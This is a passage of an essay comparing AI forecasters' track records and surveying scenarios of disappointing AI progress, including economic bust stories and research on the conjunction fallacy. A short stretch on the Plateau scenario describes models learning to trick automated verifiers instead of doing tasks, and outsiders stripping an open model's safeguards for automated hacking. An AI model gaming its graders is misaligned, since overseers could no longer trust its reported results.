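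Zitron's predictions have since become harder to check. After one of his dated predictions he wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", though he stood by the prediction, and Luu says that he made fewer dated statements from then on. He has mocked *AI 2027* for hiding behind invented company names and failing to commit to a prediction, in a piece that he titled *AI Bubble 2027* and that lists what he thinks will burst the bubble. In 2026 he told IT Brew, in *‘Complete hogwash’*, that the industry had picked 2030 for its profits because the date was too far away to check. He has a point that executives can benefit from that forecast for four years before anyone can test it. But people will be able to check it in 2030, unlike a prediction of a crash with no date.

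Zitron's claims about the present are also testable, and they have held up less well than his economic ones. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) compares an article he wrote in March 2024, asking whether AI had already peaked, with one from April 2026 saying that the bubble was starting to unwind. In the earlier article, he wrote that businesses reported no effect on revenue, and he repeatedly predicted that the technology wouldn't get much better. In another IT Brew interview, *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, he still said that models could do basically the same things as a year before, though he allowed that they might be better at coding.

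Zitron could still be right that data centers cost too much. In the same conversation with IT Brew about 2030, he estimated that companies renting out AI computing power need at least $200 billion in annual revenue for the business to make sense. Somebody could check that figure against accounts. Luu says a crash wouldn't change his view much, because the models would still exist and people would keep using them.

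Another bubble critic has judged his own predictions favorably. The Honest Broker's *Did I call the bubble top* lists three of his articles from 2025. In the first, on August 8, he asked whether this was what the top of a bubble looked like, and Meta's shares peaked four days later. In the last, on October 30, he announced that the bubble had burst, one day after Nvidia's shares hit a record. Two of his three headlines were questions, which can't be wrong. A record is the top only if the price never passes it again, so a few months of falling shares can't confirm his call.

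The journalist Nick Heer thinks Zitron's prominence is a loss for skepticism. In *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, he says that more sober critics have raised serious concerns about AI spending and company valuations, and that he finds it frustrating to see Zitron as the prominent skeptic instead. Readers who judge AI skepticism by Zitron will underrate people like Brooks.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted

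Narayanan and Kapoor's main thesis is that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, and that society has many chances to shape them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call this a very weak claim and say many readers find it almost tautological, which makes it hard to score. Luu would probably have excluded it from his audit for that reason, as with the prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or get more money. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong across the board.

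But they did make two concrete predictions. In the passage on forecasting that Alexander disputed, they said AI wouldn't "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They gave no date or probability for either prediction, so a single clear result could refute it but none could confirm it.

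The evidence on persuasion looks bad for the skeptics. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Both groups are trained humans, and the margin over the canvassers is meaningful.

The study still doesn't quite test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interest. Changing someone's opinion in a debate isn't getting them to act. Donating money is an action that leaves the giver poorer, but most donors wouldn't say they had acted against their own interest. A closer test would have AI and human experts try to talk people into a plainly bad deal, such as swapping a good pension for a worse one. No ethics committee would allow that with real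 pensions, but the test could use small sums. If AI won by a similar margin there, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to concede. Until then they can fairly say that their prediction, as worded, hasn't been disproved, although anyone who took it to mean that AI wouldn't be much more persuasive than professionals was wrong.

They expect a limit in forecasting because they think faster calculation doesn't give a machine the decisive advantage there that it does in chess. In their view, a trained team with simple tools can already extract nearly everything useful from the available data, and the rest is luck. The Forecasting Research Institute tests this with ForecastBench, which puts the same questions to AI systems and to superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction. In October 2025 the superforecasters still led, and the institute extrapolated that the best AI would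 catch up in late 2026.

To refute the prediction, AI would have to be meaningfully better than human forecasters, not just match them. The humans may also improve, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help people forecast. A team of humans with good software could therefore stay level with the software for a long time. Someone would then have to decide how much of the work the software may do before the team no longer counts as human. Narayanan and Kapoor specify simple tools, which would seem to exclude asking the AI for the answer.

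### The scenario writers' grade

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. In the scenario, superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, they would arrive after nearly 31 months, in autumn 2027, shortly before Lunt's eggnog scene. At 65%, they would arrive after about 35 months, in March 2028.

These aren't reliable forecasts. The story speeds up after its first two years because AI starts doing the research, and the pace measured in 2025 can't show whether that will happen. Kokotajlo evidently doesn't treat them as forecasts. At 65% of the pace, the story's AIs that surpass all humans at the end of 2027 would arrive around May 2029, but in January 2026 his median estimate for AGI was December 2030.

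The grade for *AI 2027* was also self-assigned, and self-grading has gone badly before in this field. Kurzweil's admirers often cite his self-graded accuracy of 86%. Luu, who had already reviewed well-known futurists in *Futurist predictions* (2022), checked the predictions behind that figure and put the accuracy at 7%. The *AI 2027* grade was at least unflattering, given as a number and revised when new data came in. Other people can redo the comparison because the scenario contains dated quantities, but they can't do the same for an essay about how institutions adapt.

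A grade for 2025 covers the least surprising part of the scenario, though. Many people who reject the intelligence explosion also expected better benchmark scores and higher spending. The scenario places the steps that skeptics consider absurd in 2027, so progress at 75% of the predicted pace is poor evidence for or against them.

### The skeptics' case in 2026

In *Promises are cheap*, Marcus complains that technology executives face no consequences for wild predictions, and he asks newspapers to report the executives' conflicts of interest and past records alongside their new promises. He mentions a database of legal cases in which lawyers submitted material that AI had made up. The database grew from 112 cases to 914 in under a year. That shows the problem hasn't gone away, but it doesn't show that models make things up more often, because many more lawyers use them and more people are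 looking for the errors. He also cites a December 2025 index on which AI could do only 2.5% of a set of online jobs, a figure that could soon be out of date.

Marcus makes one dated prediction of his own in the essay, in a parenthesis. He writes that Musk, who promised a million robotaxis by 2020 and later moved the date to 2026, won't meet the new date either. The rest of the essay is about present failings and past broken promises, and a reader could accept all of it and still expect reliable AI accountants in either three years or thirty.

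The technology writer Ramez Naam argues more directly against the *AI 2027* mechanism. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, from September 2026, he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. These are the right results to check, because they should be improving if AI is about to take over AI research. But flat results could mean a plateau, a pause before the next jump, or tests that measure the wrong skills. To make a dated prediction, Naam would have to say how long the results must stay flat before a believer should give up the idea, or where he expects them to be in 2028.

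Hanania raises a similar problem with slow diffusion. He accepts the optimists' claim that progress is fast, but asks where the growth and job losses are and how much longer we have to wait for them. The question is a good one, but it applies equally to Hanania, who doesn't say how much growth, by what year, would change his mind.

### Who has been easier to check

Brooks and *AI 2027* disagree about almost everything, but they have probably been the easiest in this dispute to hold to account. Both dated many claims at once and later revisited them in public, including the embarrassing ones. Lunt has also dated many claims but can't revisit them all until the end of 2027. Marcus offers to bet real money, but mostly on questions that don't cover what happens in the rest of the world. Zitron's predictions were easy to check until he stopped giving dates.

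When the scenario writers' median forecasts moved later, newspapers reported that they had postponed doomsday. Nobody can write that headline about essayists such as Narayanan and Kapoor. A critic who saw this happen might sensibly decide to leave out dates, which would leave less to learn from the critic's mistakes.

Scenario writers can also avoid being proved wrong, by moving the date each time and keeping the story. By Luu's account, Kurzweil did this when he kept making new predictions of very fast progress after the old ones failed. *AI 2027* has moved its medians later and then slightly earlier, with reasons each time, as both honest and stubborn forecasters do. To tell which kind they are reading, readers would need to know in advance what evidence would make the forecasters abandon the scenario's mechanism itself, such as AI reaching a particular level of coding ability without speeding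 up research.

Marcus's bet with Brundage and Lunt's list both come due in December 2027, which is also the last month of *AI 2027*, so that will be the best occasion so far to compare the three. AI that writes excellent software but no prize-winning novels could win Marcus his bet and still disprove several items on Lunt's list, leaving it unclear which skeptic was right about AI.

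## The disappointing-progress futures already in print

A few published accounts try to describe what it would be like to live through a disappointing decade of AI progress, which a bet that pays out in December 2027 can't show. They include work by a European think tank, a blogger, a newsletter writer, government advisers and international economists, and they disagree about what goes wrong first.

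### A ceiling and one last training run

Among published scenarios of disappointing AI progress, *Plateau* is the closest in form to *AI 2027*. It is one of five scenarios by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), all free online and each with two endings. CFG chose them partly for plausibility and partly to make policymakers think. It describes the set as "not predictive" and gives *Plateau* no probability. It stopped updating the content in April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out.

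In *Plateau*, developers run out of good text on the internet and fall back on the substitute that Marcus says works only in some areas. Models practice tasks by trial and error while a piece of software, called a verifier, grades each attempt. Every new kind of task needs its own verifier, and models often learn to trick the verifier instead of doing the task. When companies let AI write the verifiers, cheating gets easier. The story puts dates on what follows:

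- Late 2025: Accountants use AI agents every day to reconcile financial statements, but general-purpose agents are slow and get lost online. Money for huge data centers becomes harder to find. A renewed US–China trade war raises building costs, and by early 2026 analysts think an American recession is overwhelmingly likely.
- Mid-2026: The largest models use more than 100 times as much computing power as GPT-4, but only because investors paid for the data centers before the downturn. Coding agents are routine in software teams.
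- Late 2026: Progress slows further. Companies get better at distillation, which means compressing a large model into a small one, so capable models run on phones. Talk of an AI arms race has mostly died down, because the systems no longer look decisive in a war.
- Early 2027: FrontierAI, the story's leading company, starts a final training run with five times the computing power of any public model so far.

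In the ending called *A bright winter*, the new model is only slightly better. FrontierAI's chief executive remarks that an "AI winter", a period when money and interest leave the field, may be starting. AI shares plunge, and startups fold or turn into consultancies. Ordinary users hardly suffer. Coding assistants and digital companions each keep tens of millions of users, free models hold prices down, and doctors learn to cross-check the AI's suggestions. Investors cautiously return during 2028, and by 2029 most people think of AI as just another tool.

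In *Decentralised mayhem*, the training run succeeds, and FrontierAI's agent is reliable enough to revive excitement about AI. Four months later a rival, OmniAI, releases a comparable model that anyone can download. Outsiders remove its safeguards by December 2027, and criminals use it to automate hacking. Ransomware hits shops, delivery networks and town governments. The US, the EU and China hurriedly ban the open publication of large models. By 2029 small businesses have to buy protection from the AI industry, whose models made the attacks possible.

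Only one ending of *Plateau* shows disappointing progress throughout. In the other, the plateau ends after a year or two, which is a useful warning for anyone tempted to cut a safety budget after a slow year. Both endings stop in 2029, so neither shows what fifteen flat years would do to schools or public finances.

The fork is also less useful to a policymaker than the one in *AI 2027*, where a committee votes and readers can ask how they would have voted. This one depends on whether an experiment works. The choices come later, in *Decentralised mayhem*, when officials treat the breakthrough as an isolated success and European governments decline to restrict open models because their hospitals and public services depend on them.

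### Mediocre AI that people use anyway

Titotal's *Slopworld 2035* ends in a much worse future, though its AI never gets very good. He says the scenario, which is free to read, is not a forecast. Despite the year in the title, he gives almost no dates, beyond starting the trouble in the late 2020s and mentioning a few elections.

AI companies in the story have raised enormous sums by promising superhuman machines. Bad decisions by the US government have left the world economy dependent on excitement about AI. But AI improves only gradually, except where data is easy to collect or generate, and user numbers start to level off. The companies need AI to take over jobs before investors lose patience, so they sell it as a replacement for workers even though it can't do the jobs.

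The badly designed apartment building shows how this could be profitable. Vastum, the story's central corporation, buys an architecture firm and replaces 99% of its architects with a chatbot that seems to design buildings but only fills in a form. An ordinary program then assembles a building from a library of ready-made rooms, hidden workers in India take over whenever a customer gets frustrated, and one overworked architect swaps in cheaper materials. The finished building has its basement in the wrong place for the pipes, black mold, and steps that keep wheelchairs out. The developer still makes more money than he would have with a real architect. Vastum loses money on the deal, but its investors accept the loss because they expect it to dominate the market later. The tenants have to live with the defects because a housing shortage leaves them nowhere else to go.

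The mechanism is incentives, and the AI needs little beyond a convincing manner. The buyer and the seller both get what they want for a while. The architects who could point out the faults have lost their jobs, so people dismiss them as bitter. Titotal then repeats the pattern in medicine, teaching and science. Journals accept AI-written papers, and planes crash after companies lay off 90% of air traffic controllers. The AI gets worse because fewer real experts are producing work for it to learn from. By the time the military puts it in the nuclear warning system, it has reached human level mainly because people have stopped thinking for themselves.

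He ties the steps to things that had already happened by April 2025. Amazon presented some grocery stores as fully automated, but remote workers in India reviewed 70% of the transactions. A translation company pays one freelancer the lower proofreading rate for fixing machine translations, although fixing them takes nearly as long as translating from scratch.

Titotal also says that a backlash and new laws would probably stop his scenario long before things got so bad, because the public already dislikes technology companies. The plot depends on a small group of rich people being powerful enough to ignore voters, and he doubts the rich have that much power. Even so, he thinks it is more likely than the usual stories of AI doom, because it requires neither superintelligence nor AI with bad goals. Better AI wouldn't necessarily remove the danger, which remains for as long as people's trust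 in the systems grows faster than the systems' abilities.

### The money runs out

Unlike titotal, Zitron believes the future he describes is coming. In *AI Bubble 2027*, from August 2025, he says he will attempt something similar to *AI 2027*, but without the narrative format or a strict timeline. The opening is free, and the rest of the 54-minute piece is for paying subscribers.

He defines a burst as a series of events, perhaps taking more than a year, in which big technology companies pull back, investment dries up, and AI companies fail because they can't raise money, go public or find a buyer. The free part lists conditions for this: slowing growth at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on; a shortage of venture capital; the collapse of OpenAI or Anthropic; a statement by Meta, Google, Amazon or Microsoft that it has built enough; and the failure of CoreWeave, a heavily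 indebted company that rents out AI computing power. He cites an investor's estimate that venture capitalists would run out of money in six quarters at their current pace, which he takes to mean a full collapse around February 2027. He gives no probability for any of this.

Zitron commits to less in his later pieces. *The Ways The AI Bubble Might Burst* puts the crash weeks, months or another year away and offers subscribers scenarios that range "from likely to possible". In *What If...We're In An AI Bubble? (Part 1)*, he calls precise, time-based predictions almost impossible and says he is mixing his reporting with a little fiction. He takes the format from a Marvel comic that imagines alternative versions of its heroes' stories. Subscribers get the answers to seven questions, such as what happens if data centers aren't really getting built. So Zitron has moved closer to writing scenarios,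 but mostly for subscribers only.

The fullest chain of events outside the paywall is in *What If...We're In An AI Bubble? (Part 2)*:

1. Data center construction slows to a crawl.
2. OpenAI and Anthropic can't expand much beyond the computing power they already have.
3. Those two companies account for half of the future revenue that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have under contract, so the three can't earn most of what they have promised shareholders.
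4. Most of the $178.5 billion that US data center projects borrowed in 2025 goes unpaid, because repayment depended on revenue from buildings that don't exist.
5. Nvidia struggles to sell its next generation of chips, since customers have nowhere to put them.
6. Banks stop lending, and hardly anyone can build without loans.

Lenders would have reason to be nervous if Zitron's figures are right. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $44 billion and would bring in $10 billion to $15 billion a year. It would need to run full for roughly three to four and a half years to cover its construction, not counting electricity or interest. He expects some buildings to open with chips that are already three years old.

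This is the best part of his case because each step explains the next. The chain begins with builders, and it would run the same way if models kept improving and demand for them was strong. He doesn't think demand is strong. He says OpenAI and Anthropic take most of the available capacity, creating an illusion of wider demand.

He also says he would be wrong only if all the planned data centers opened, OpenAI earned and raised $852 billion in four years, the economics of AI improved dramatically, and hundreds of startups justified $400 billion a year of spending on computing. Those conditions are far too demanding. If OpenAI found $600 billion and a third of the data centers never opened, investors would lose a lot of money but the industry would survive. By his test he would still be right, even though that outcome looks nothing like the collapse he predicts.

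The International Monetary Fund has quantified a smaller fall. Its October 2025 outlook (IMF, 2025) compared the AI boom with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Optimism about a new technology raises share prices, which pays for an investment boom and makes shareholders feel rich enough to keep spending. Each of these effects can reverse. According to Fortune (2025), the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that a burst bubble could sharply slow business investment and consumer spending.

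The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) includes a scenario in which a moderate correction in AI share prices and tighter credit lower global growth by 0.4 percentage points compared with the baseline. Growth of 3%, for example, would become about 2.6%. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so the loss would be around $450 billion, which is painful but far from a depression. In a worse case, share prices fall further, productivity disappoints, and the losses are concentrated in regions that depend heavily on technology.

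A finance ministry can use an estimate like this to decide how large a shortfall to plan for, but the estimate doesn't cover which companies fail, who buys their data centers or whether AI keeps getting better in the meantime.

### What government advisers wrote

The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) had a scenario called *AI Disappoints* before titotal or Zitron wrote theirs. It was one of five in GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), along with scenarios such as *AI Disrupts the Workforce* and *Advanced AI on a Knife Edge*. More than 70 experts helped develop the set in 2023, but GO-Science says it came out only in April 2025.

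The method helps explain why officials wrote a disappointing future when so few skeptics had. GO-Science's team chose five major uncertainties, such as capability and safety, and defined two extremes for each, which gives 32 combinations. They removed incoherent combinations until 13 remained, and experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. Because capability was one of the uncertainties, half of the 32 combinations assumed it would be low, so nobody on the team had to be a skeptic to consider a disappointing future. By 2023 the procedure had led to a kind of scenario that two years of argument over *AI 2027* mostly failed to produce.

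In June 2026, GO-Science rewrote the whole set of scenarios, which is free to read. AI progress slows in two of the five new scenarios, *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier*. The office doesn't estimate how likely any of the five is.

In *Slow Burn*, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialist data are scarce and current model designs reach their limits. A market correction in 2028 squeezes credit and British business investment. Many startups collapse, but large technology companies hold up and Britain avoids a recession. By 2030 the market has mostly recovered, and AI companies concentrate on selling products based on existing models. Businesses use AI widely but restrict what it may do unsupervised, partly because of legal liability. Populist parties campaign against AI. Job losses are mostly limited to junior roles and a few industries, such as customer service and accountancy.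 Many young people depend on AI companions for friendship or romance. If the obstacles last, AI's economic legacy by 2040 could be modest, like that of computers in the 1990s. But slow years could also leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough, which is also the main worry in *Decentralised mayhem*.

AI is equally limited in *Open Frontier*, but the cause is a geopolitical conflict that disrupts the chip supply after 2028. Businesses switch to cheaper models that anyone can download, and in 2028 the leading companies' valuations fall and set off a wider correction. Low prices help AI spread, so adoption is significant and job losses are considerable, but the economic gain is still modest. China supplies AI to most of the world outside the US and Europe. Criminals use the same cheap models, and defenses generally lag behind.

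Both slow scenarios score 1 on GO-Science's capability scale of 1 to 5, but a 1 still means AI substantially more capable than in 2026. In *Slow Burn*, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and makes phone calls or bookings as well as a competent assistant. Someone with Marcus's doubts about reliability might find even this future too optimistic.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has published a scenario with a more literal plateau. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four futures, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It measures each against the OECD's own indicators of AI capability and offers all four as a baseline for other people's analysis.

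In the *Progress Stalls* future, as the Indian newspaper The Northlines summarizes it, the best systems in 2030 can do roughly what they could when the paper came out in February 2026. They finish in minutes some tasks that would take a person hours, but they still make things up, and people have to write detailed instructions and check the results. Companies keep building products on existing AI. In one variation AI remains a narrow tool, and another adds simple agents. The paper treats all four of its futures as plausible. Models have improved since February, so a stall that began now would leave them somewhat more capable than the paper describes.

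### What happened in 2025 and 2026

*Plateau* makes the most claims about these two years, and it was wrong about money for most of that time. In its story, funding for big data centers becomes scarce from late 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta actually planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware.

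The mistake came from expecting the trade war to hurt AI investment, when AI investment was helping to protect the economy from the trade war. In the story, a trade war pushes America toward recession, and frightened investors abandon AI. The trade war did heat up. In October 2025, Trump threatened 100% duties on everything the US imports from China, and share prices fell sharply. But Gourinchas said that AI spending had helped offset the damage from tariffs, as Fortune reported, and by January 2026 the IMF was describing a boom driven by technology.

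*Plateau* also has progress flattening during 2026. By June, GO-Science was citing METR's finding that leading models could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, succeeding around half the time, while warning that this doesn't show they can do the same in messier work. The story correctly predicted that coding agents would become routine and, if Narayanan's measurements are right, that general-purpose agents would still be unreliable. It also had a European company almost catching up with the American and Chinese leaders before the end of 2025, which did not happen.

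Titotal's story was closer on investment, which soars while the AI lags behind its reputation. The story's economy also depends on enthusiasm for AI and resembles an exaggerated form of what Gourinchas described.

Then AI shares fell in November 2026. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) attributes the drop to a leadership crisis at Nvidia, strong gains by Democrats in the midterm elections, and circular financing, in which AI companies invest in and buy from one another. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reports that seven of the largest technology companies lost more than $4 trillion in value in a month and a half. It quotes an analyst who thought the elections had shown that American voters aren't fans of AI, given the many local ballot measures to restrict data centers. This looks like the start of the backlash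 that titotal expected would keep his own scenario from happening.

*The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank found free cash flow turned negative in 2026 at most of the giant US cloud companies. These companies were spending more than they brought in and borrowing to cover the gap. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that Dell's shares dropped even after the company raised its forecasts for the third time that year.

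Here are several of Zitron's conditions, compared with the situation on December 1, 2026:

| Condition for the burst | What had happened | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's growth slows | quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the year before | Croucher |
| going public is "nigh-on impossible" for OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic raised $91 billion in its stock market debut | The Standard |
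| even a successful listing exposes bad economics | Anthropic's shares briefly fell below their $83 offer price, then rose to about $111 | The Business Times |
| CoreWeave dies | still trading, but the yield on its 2031 bonds reached almost 18% | Reuters |
| markets demand proof that AI pays | good results no longer lifted share prices | Reuters |

Zitron was badly wrong about the stock market debut and, so far, about Nvidia's sales. He was right that investors would start asking about returns, and his worry about CoreWeave looks reasonable, since buyers who want 18% a year see a serious risk of not getting their money back. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had collapsed.

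This might be the start of the crash or only a bad month. Fakti's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026), a Bulgarian report on a Wall Street Journal analysis, says the S&P 500 had fallen 11.6% from its October peak. The Journal's columnist James Mackintosh thought a "mini-bubble" in data centers and their suppliers had burst, but that nobody could yet tell whether the larger AI bubble was deflating too. By December 1, the index had recovered roughly half the loss and was up about 8% for the year. Zitron's definition of a burst allows more than a year of scattered events, so he could count November as the first even if prices recovered for months. February 2027, the date he took from the venture capital estimate, is a better test.

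The IMF's scenario fits November surprisingly well. It combines a moderate fall in AI share prices with tighter credit, and Croucher notes that the Federal Reserve was still raising interest rates while the yield on ten-year government bonds was near 5%. It will take several quarters to find out whether growth slows by anything like 0.4 percent. GO-Science had placed its market correction in 2028, more than a year after the real fall.

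### Eight combinations and the empty ones

Most of these futures differ in whether AI capability stalls or advances, whether investment holds up or collapses, and whether adoption is slow or fast, which gives eight combinations. Sorting the accounts into these combinations takes some judgment. In the table, a stall includes a sharp slowdown, and a collapse includes any correction big enough to cut off funding for a while.

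| Capability | Investment | Adoption | Published scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| stalls | holds | slow | none |
| stalls | holds | fast | *Slopworld 2035*, and probably *A Medium Scenario* |
| stalls | collapses | slow | *A bright winter*, *Slow Burn*, Zitron's bubble pieces |
| stalls | collapses | fast | *Open Frontier*, though its adoption is only moderate |
| advances | holds | slow | none |
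| advances | holds | fast | *AI 2027* and many others, so not a disappointing future |
| advances | collapses | slow | none |
| advances | collapses | fast | none |

*Decentralised mayhem* changes rows when the plateau ends. The OECD's *Progress Stalls* is about capability and the IMF's estimate is about investment, so neither belongs in a single row. Zitron's place is also arguable, because his chain of events doesn't require AI to stall, but he has generally said models aren't improving much.

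A search for published scenarios found none for four of the eight rows. The search may have missed some, since banks and insurers write scenarios for clients and writers publish in languages other than English. Some of Zitron's answers for subscribers might also belong in an empty row.

The most surprising gap is the future in which AI keeps advancing, investment holds up and adoption is slow, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly that. Their refusal to write it only partly explains the gap. CFG considered whether more than a billion people would use AI every week, but treated that as a result of how capable AI is and how its developers compete, so none of its nine basic questions covers the speed of adoption. GO-Science treats adoption as a separate uncertainty, but its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, though it acknowledges that laws, organizations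 or culture could keep adoption of advanced AI low. Both methods therefore steer scenario writers away from the future that the best-known critics of *AI 2027* predict, even when those writers don't disagree with the critics.

The office could fill this gap without much new work. *Slow Burn* already includes the lawsuits, the cautious hospitals and the populist parties. A writer could keep those obstacles but let the models improve as quickly as they do in GO-Science's middle scenarios, so that AI could do most of what a remote worker does. The writer would then have to explain why the obstacles lasted, or show them giving way within a few years, which would count against Narayanan and Kapoor.

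In two other empty rows, the money disappears while the technology continues to improve. This happened to the internet after 2000, and Croucher argues that AI could likewise thrive while many of the companies that pay for it falter. In every published bust in the table, however, the technology also disappoints. The difference matters to someone with an office job and a pension in technology shares. In *Slow Burn*, the pension shrinks for a couple of years, but the job is probably safe because the AI can't do it.

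Investors might instead lose their money because competition has made excellent AI almost free. Employers would then adopt it faster, so the same person could lose their savings and salary in the same year. The government would pay more in unemployment benefits and collect less tax from technology companies and their shareholders. *Open Frontier* comes closest to this scenario, since cheap models cause its crash, but its AI is too limited to replace most office workers.

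If adoption stayed slow, the advancing technology might pass to whoever bought the bankrupt companies' data centers and hired their researchers. A government or a foreign rival could buy the data centers at a discount. The public might notice little until the new owners had a product to sell.

In the remaining empty row, AI stalls, few people find much use for it, and the spending continues anyway. That would need funders who don't answer to ordinary investors. The US and Chinese governments might each keep paying for fear that the other would find the breakthrough first, and a rich founder who controlled a company's votes could keep spending for years. Electricity bills would rise, and engineers and public money would be tied up for a decade in something that barely improved, without a crash for newspapers to report.

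## What a one-sided set of stories does to readers' judgment

The four empty rows matter if people judge a possible future partly by whether someone has written its story, rather than by the evidence alone, and Marcus suspects they do. In his reply to *AI 2027*, he says that people love concrete, vivid scenarios but aren't good at estimating probabilities from them, and that this scenario's effect comes more from narrative technique than from forecasting.

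The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him spot the techniques. One is to change the subject just where a reader might ask how Agent-3 works. The story moves to a briefing where the president and his advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent, so the reader gets the opinion of fictional officials instead of an explanation. Another is to shift from neutral language early on to emotional language later. The supplements are drier and more technical, but presumably far fewer people have read them.

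### Linda and the forecasters

Marcus's example is Linda, a character in a psychology experiment about the conjunction rule. The rule is that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens, so the rule holds whether or not A and B affect each other.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda to 142 undergraduates as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy major who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and had taken part in antinuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second option, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.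 The extra detail makes the description sound more like Linda, and the students apparently judged probability by resemblance.

People who judge a feminist bank teller more probable than a bank teller may not be taking "probable" in the mathematical sense. Tversky and Kahneman avoided the word by asking 60 students which statement they would rather bet on to win $10, and 56% still picked the feminist bank teller. Statistical training helped more, though 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the mistake. Medical expertise didn't help. In a task about a patient's likely symptoms, an average of 91% of internists ranked a rare symptom combined with a common one as more likely than the rare symptom alone.

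In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the US and the Soviet Union in 1983, and gave it 0.14% on average. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete break in relations that year, and gave the pair 0.47%, more than three times as much. The invasion made the pair seem more likely because it supplied a reason for the break.

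Their explanation is that it is easier to judge how likely a break would be after an invasion than how likely it is that both will happen. The answer to the easier question is much higher, and it raises the estimate for both events together.

A long scenario gives a reader many chances to make this mistake. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones. A sensible reader would not object to any of them, but the chance of the whole story is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Readers who finish about as confident as they felt at each step overestimate the story's chances more than sevenfold.

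The rule counts just as much against a skeptic's story. If five steps in *A bright winter* each have an 80% chance, the chance of all five happening is about 33%, and the story contains many more details than that. Anyone who expects AGI soon could multiply the probabilities in *Slopworld 2035* just as Marcus did for *AI 2027*. Marcus's own claim, that things almost certainly won't go as *AI 2027* describes, would be true in thousands of different futures. It is therefore far more likely to be true than any scenario, but also much harder to picture.

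### One draw from a large pile

Defenders of detailed scenarios have a good reply to the point about probability. In a forum discussion about whether such writing had gone too far, one defender said that people who study AI have in mind a wide range of possible futures, with many unknowns. He said the best way to start explaining that range to an outsider is to sample one future from it and write it up. The details make that future concrete and don't need to be correct.

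Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be more useful than a forecast of 3% to 12%, even though the wider range is more likely to be right. So a reader commits a fallacy by treating a story's detail as a sign that it is likely, but a writer doesn't commit one by telling a detailed story.

Writers don't choose their scenarios at random, which is a problem for the reply. A random draw from Lifland's own beliefs in April 2025 would probably have produced a slower future than *AI 2027*, but he and his colleagues wrote about the single most likely year. Other writers choose the future that most needs a warning.

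Suppose ten writers each think there is a 30% chance of very rapid progress, and each writes one story. If each chose a future at random according to those odds, about three stories would describe very rapid progress and seven would describe slower progress. If each instead writes about the fast future because it is more alarming, all ten stories describe very rapid progress. Together they look like a consensus that it will happen, even though every writer has been honest and may even have printed the 30% in a footnote.

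Titotal has a different objection, which would apply even if the set of stories were perfectly balanced. Fiction works because readers suspend disbelief, and he says this leads them to accept whatever they read in a story, when they need to question a forecast. He puts the evidence for his own story in a separate section with sources, and explains in another why the story probably won't come true. That is good practice, though readers still have to stop enjoying the story and start doubting it.

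### Imagining one outcome

Some experiments come closer to reading a story about the future. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 undergraduates imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Students who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Carroll attributes this to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely when it comes to mind more easily.

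In another experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for the reigning college football champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, but the exercise didn't change their predictions of its record. Similarly, a story about AI might make a striking event such as AGI seem likelier without changing what readers expect for ordinary quantities such as next year's economic growth.

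Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the outcome they had imagined, and this made no difference. If that carries over, a reader of *AI 2027* might find the scenario more likely just from picturing the committee's 6–4 vote, without being convinced by the reasoning about research speedups.

Imagining an outcome can also affect what people do. In a 1982 experiment by Gregory and colleagues, homeowners who had imagined watching and enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they later had the chance.

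### Splitting a possibility into parts

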